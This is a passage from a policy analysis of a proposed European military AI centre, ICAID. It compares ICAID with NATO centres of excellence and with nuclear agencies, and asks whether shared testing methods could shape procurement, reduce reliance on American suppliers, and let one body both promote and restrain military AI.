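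### Can a small centre change what armies buy and do?

There is stronger evidence on what armies do. Every year thousands of people practise for a major attack in Locked Shields, and the Tallinn centre doesn't have to employ them all because countries send their own teams. In 2025 the centre also taught nearly 600 people in person and about 8,000 online, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's catalogue. Some of them very likely changed a procedure when they went home, but attendance figures cannot show how many did.

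There is much less evidence about the centres' effect on purchases. The catalogue's entries for Tallinn and Toulouse list exercises, courses, research and doctrine, but no contract that a ministry changed because of a centre's work. This is weak evidence that the centres do not affect purchases, because a catalogue of services is not the obvious place to report such changes and Toulouse has been at full strength for less than a year.

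Another centre, near Madrid, comes closer to what ICAID would do. It works on improvised explosive devices, has more than 60 staff and keeps a database of equipment for countering them. It is also custodian of two NATO standardisation agreements. The centre doesn't build jammers, but an army that wants to buy one can use its database and the standards. ICAID would have about half as many staff, and its subject changes faster.

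Because military AI changes quickly, Tallinn's yearly exercise, Locked Shields, is a better model for ICAID than the Tallinn Manual. The first manual took four years, which was acceptable because international law changes slowly. If ICAID's staff started a comparable handbook on testing in 2027, it would appear in 2031, when many of the systems they had in mind would be obsolete. Locked Shields began two years after the Tallinn centre's founding, and its organisers can revise it every year. ICAID's equivalent could be a yearly trial in which each army runs its own detectors on new images and fills in the same report.

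Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to ICAID. European governments took cyber defence more seriously after the attacks on Estonia, and would have done so without a centre in Tallinn. Armies will probably test AI more carefully after a few expensive failures, with or without ICAID.

Tender documents would provide some of the best evidence. EU governments publish many defence contract notices, though not the most secret ones. If, by the end of 2029, at least three of the five countries require suppliers to report results in ICAID's format, sceptics will have underestimated the centre. A ministry rejecting or renegotiating a purchase because of such a result would be even stronger evidence. The sceptics will have been right if the centre has produced only conferences and course certificates by then.

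The countries could learn more by adopting the methods at different times. If Sweden started in 2028 and Italy in 2030, for example, researchers could compare how often each army switched off new AI systems within a year of buying them, before and after adopting the methods. Even five countries would be too few for firm statistics, but a large drop in both Sweden and Italy soon after each adopted the methods would strongly suggest that the methods helped.

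### Would common methods reduce dependence on American suppliers?

None of the three centres was set up to do this, so their records offer little evidence about it. But European-led centres can attract the United States as well as Europeans, since it had joined the Tallinn centre by 2023 and in 2026 wanted to join the one in Toulouse. A common method is therefore not inherently anti-American, and the United States might even want to help shape it.

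The Helsinki centre shows that such a body can survive the loss of its American member. The centre's director, Teija Tiilikainen, called the withdrawal regrettable and was still clarifying the practical consequences when the centre announced it. But one country's contribution to a group of experts is far easier to replace than the software a headquarters uses every day.

A fair test could also increase Europe's dependence on American software. Suppose five armies hide 100 vehicles in an exercise and give the same data to three command systems. Palantir's Maven finds 95 of the vehicles, and two European products find 80 and 70. A hesitant minister would then have a good reason to buy Maven. If one of the European products found 93, the minister could choose it with much less risk. That score would help a small European company more than a good score would help Palantir, which can already point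 to years of use in war. Common test methods therefore help European suppliers only if their products are nearly as good as the competition, and they don't reduce dependence on foreign chips.

A government is less dependent on an American supplier if it could switch to another. Counting American contracts doesn't measure this, because a government may buy an American product even when it could easily buy another. If Warsaw has test results for a European alternative when its Maven contract runs out around the end of 2031, and uses them to switch or to get better terms, common methods will have reduced its dependence. If all five countries have used the methods for years and none has a workable alternative when its contract ends, they will still be just as dependent, although better informed.

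Repeated trials without the supplier's help would show sooner whether a headquarters is becoming less dependent on that supplier. It might, for example, run its system alone for two weeks in 2028 and two months in 2030. ICAID could take some credit if the improvement came from contract terms its staff had recommended.

### Can one body both promote military AI and restrain it?

The Tallinn centre has combined something like these two roles for years, teaching officers to attack networks and explaining what the law forbids them to do. Its Crossed Swords exercise, which had more than 200 participants in 2025 and ran again in November 2026, trains people in both offensive and defensive cyber operations. The centre also published the Tallinn Manual and, in 2025, a handbook to help governments work out their own positions on how international law applies to cyber activities.

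But explaining the law is easier than telling a paying member that its new system is unsafe. The Tallinn Manual is not binding, and the centre does not police its members' operations. Its steering committee, on which each sponsoring country has one vote, decides the budget and yearly programme. If ICAID's partners adopt this model, governments will be able to vote on whether the centre looks into their own failures.

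The centres in Toulouse and Helsinki help less with this question because neither has to tell a member to stop using a weapon. The Toulouse space centre aims to help improve space power, which is plainly promotion, while the Helsinki centre mostly studies what hostile states do to its members.

Nuclear energy offers more relevant precedents, and Lecornu compared AMIAD to France's atomic energy commission. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion had weakened regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency still combines two such roles, promoting civilian nuclear technology and checking that states do not divert material to weapons. Its inspectors can do this because states have signed agreements that let them in, whereas the published plans for ICAID include no inspectors.

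The clearest evidence that ICAID could restrain its members would be an unfavourable test result. Suppose one in five military AI systems has a fault serious enough to justify limits on its use. If members shared 20 test reports through the centre, covering a fair sample of systems, there would be only about a 1% chance that none revealed such a fault. Twenty clean reports would therefore suggest that the tests were too easy or that members were withholding bad results. A report that led France to restrict one of AMIAD's own systems would be strong evidence of the centre's independence.

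Even that would not satisfy campaigners who object to autonomous weapons, however reliable. To persuade them, the members would have to give up a use of AI that had passed the tests.
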